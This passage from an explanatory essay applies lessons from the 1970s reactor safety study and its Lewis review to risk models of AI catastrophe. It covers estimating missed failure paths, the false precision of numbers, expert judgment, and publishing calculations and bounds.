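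A second team can also help estimate roughly how many paths remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team lists 12 paths and the second lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's paths. If it found about half of all paths, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Teams that have read the same literature will tend to miss the same paths, so the true number missing is probably higher. Lewis and colleagues argued that no tree can be proven complete, and that analysts should give reasonable assurance that what they left out is small.

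### Do numbers lend false authority?

Critics of the reactor study objected to both its numbers and how it presented them. In 1974, Dixy Lee Ray, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds are exact, so the comparison made a very uncertain estimate sound precise. Congressman Morris Udall later complained of a "misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness" of the study's conclusions. Lewis and colleagues agreed that the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest, understated the uncertainty.

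The danger is greater for AI because more of the numbers are opinions. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgment in the reactor study and compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds match the results closely over the long run. They also noted that the experts on Rasmussen's team had judged individual steps, many of which resembled events they knew well, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt directly. The reviewers advised extra caution for events outside all experience, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Many steps in a model of AI catastrophe are of this kind.

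The argument for stating numbers anyway is that people can correct them. Reviewers found the control-rod mistake because Rasmussen's team had written down a formula. Lewis and colleagues remark that this method caused the most uproar because it was mathematically well defined, not because it mattered most to the conclusions. On vaguer questions, each side tended to call the other wrong without being able to prove it. If the team had only called the failure of three rods "very unlikely", nobody could have shown that its reasoning was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

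Readers need to be able to follow the calculation behind a model's result. Lewis and colleagues called the reactor study "inscrutable" and said this had made outside review very difficult. The 2026 bow-tie was easier to check because readers could recalculate its total from the published inputs. Participants in the AI workshop also said that an organisation should not audit a model it helped to build.

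On balance, an explicit estimate is better than an implicit one if the modeller publishes the calculation and reports more than a single figure. Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds instead of a point estimate where evidence is poor, provided the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. For the bow-tie with racing added, the modeller could report a risk of about 3 percent without a race and 32 percent with one, and state that the gap comes from assumed multipliers. A reader who doubted the multipliers could then replace them and recalculate the risk.
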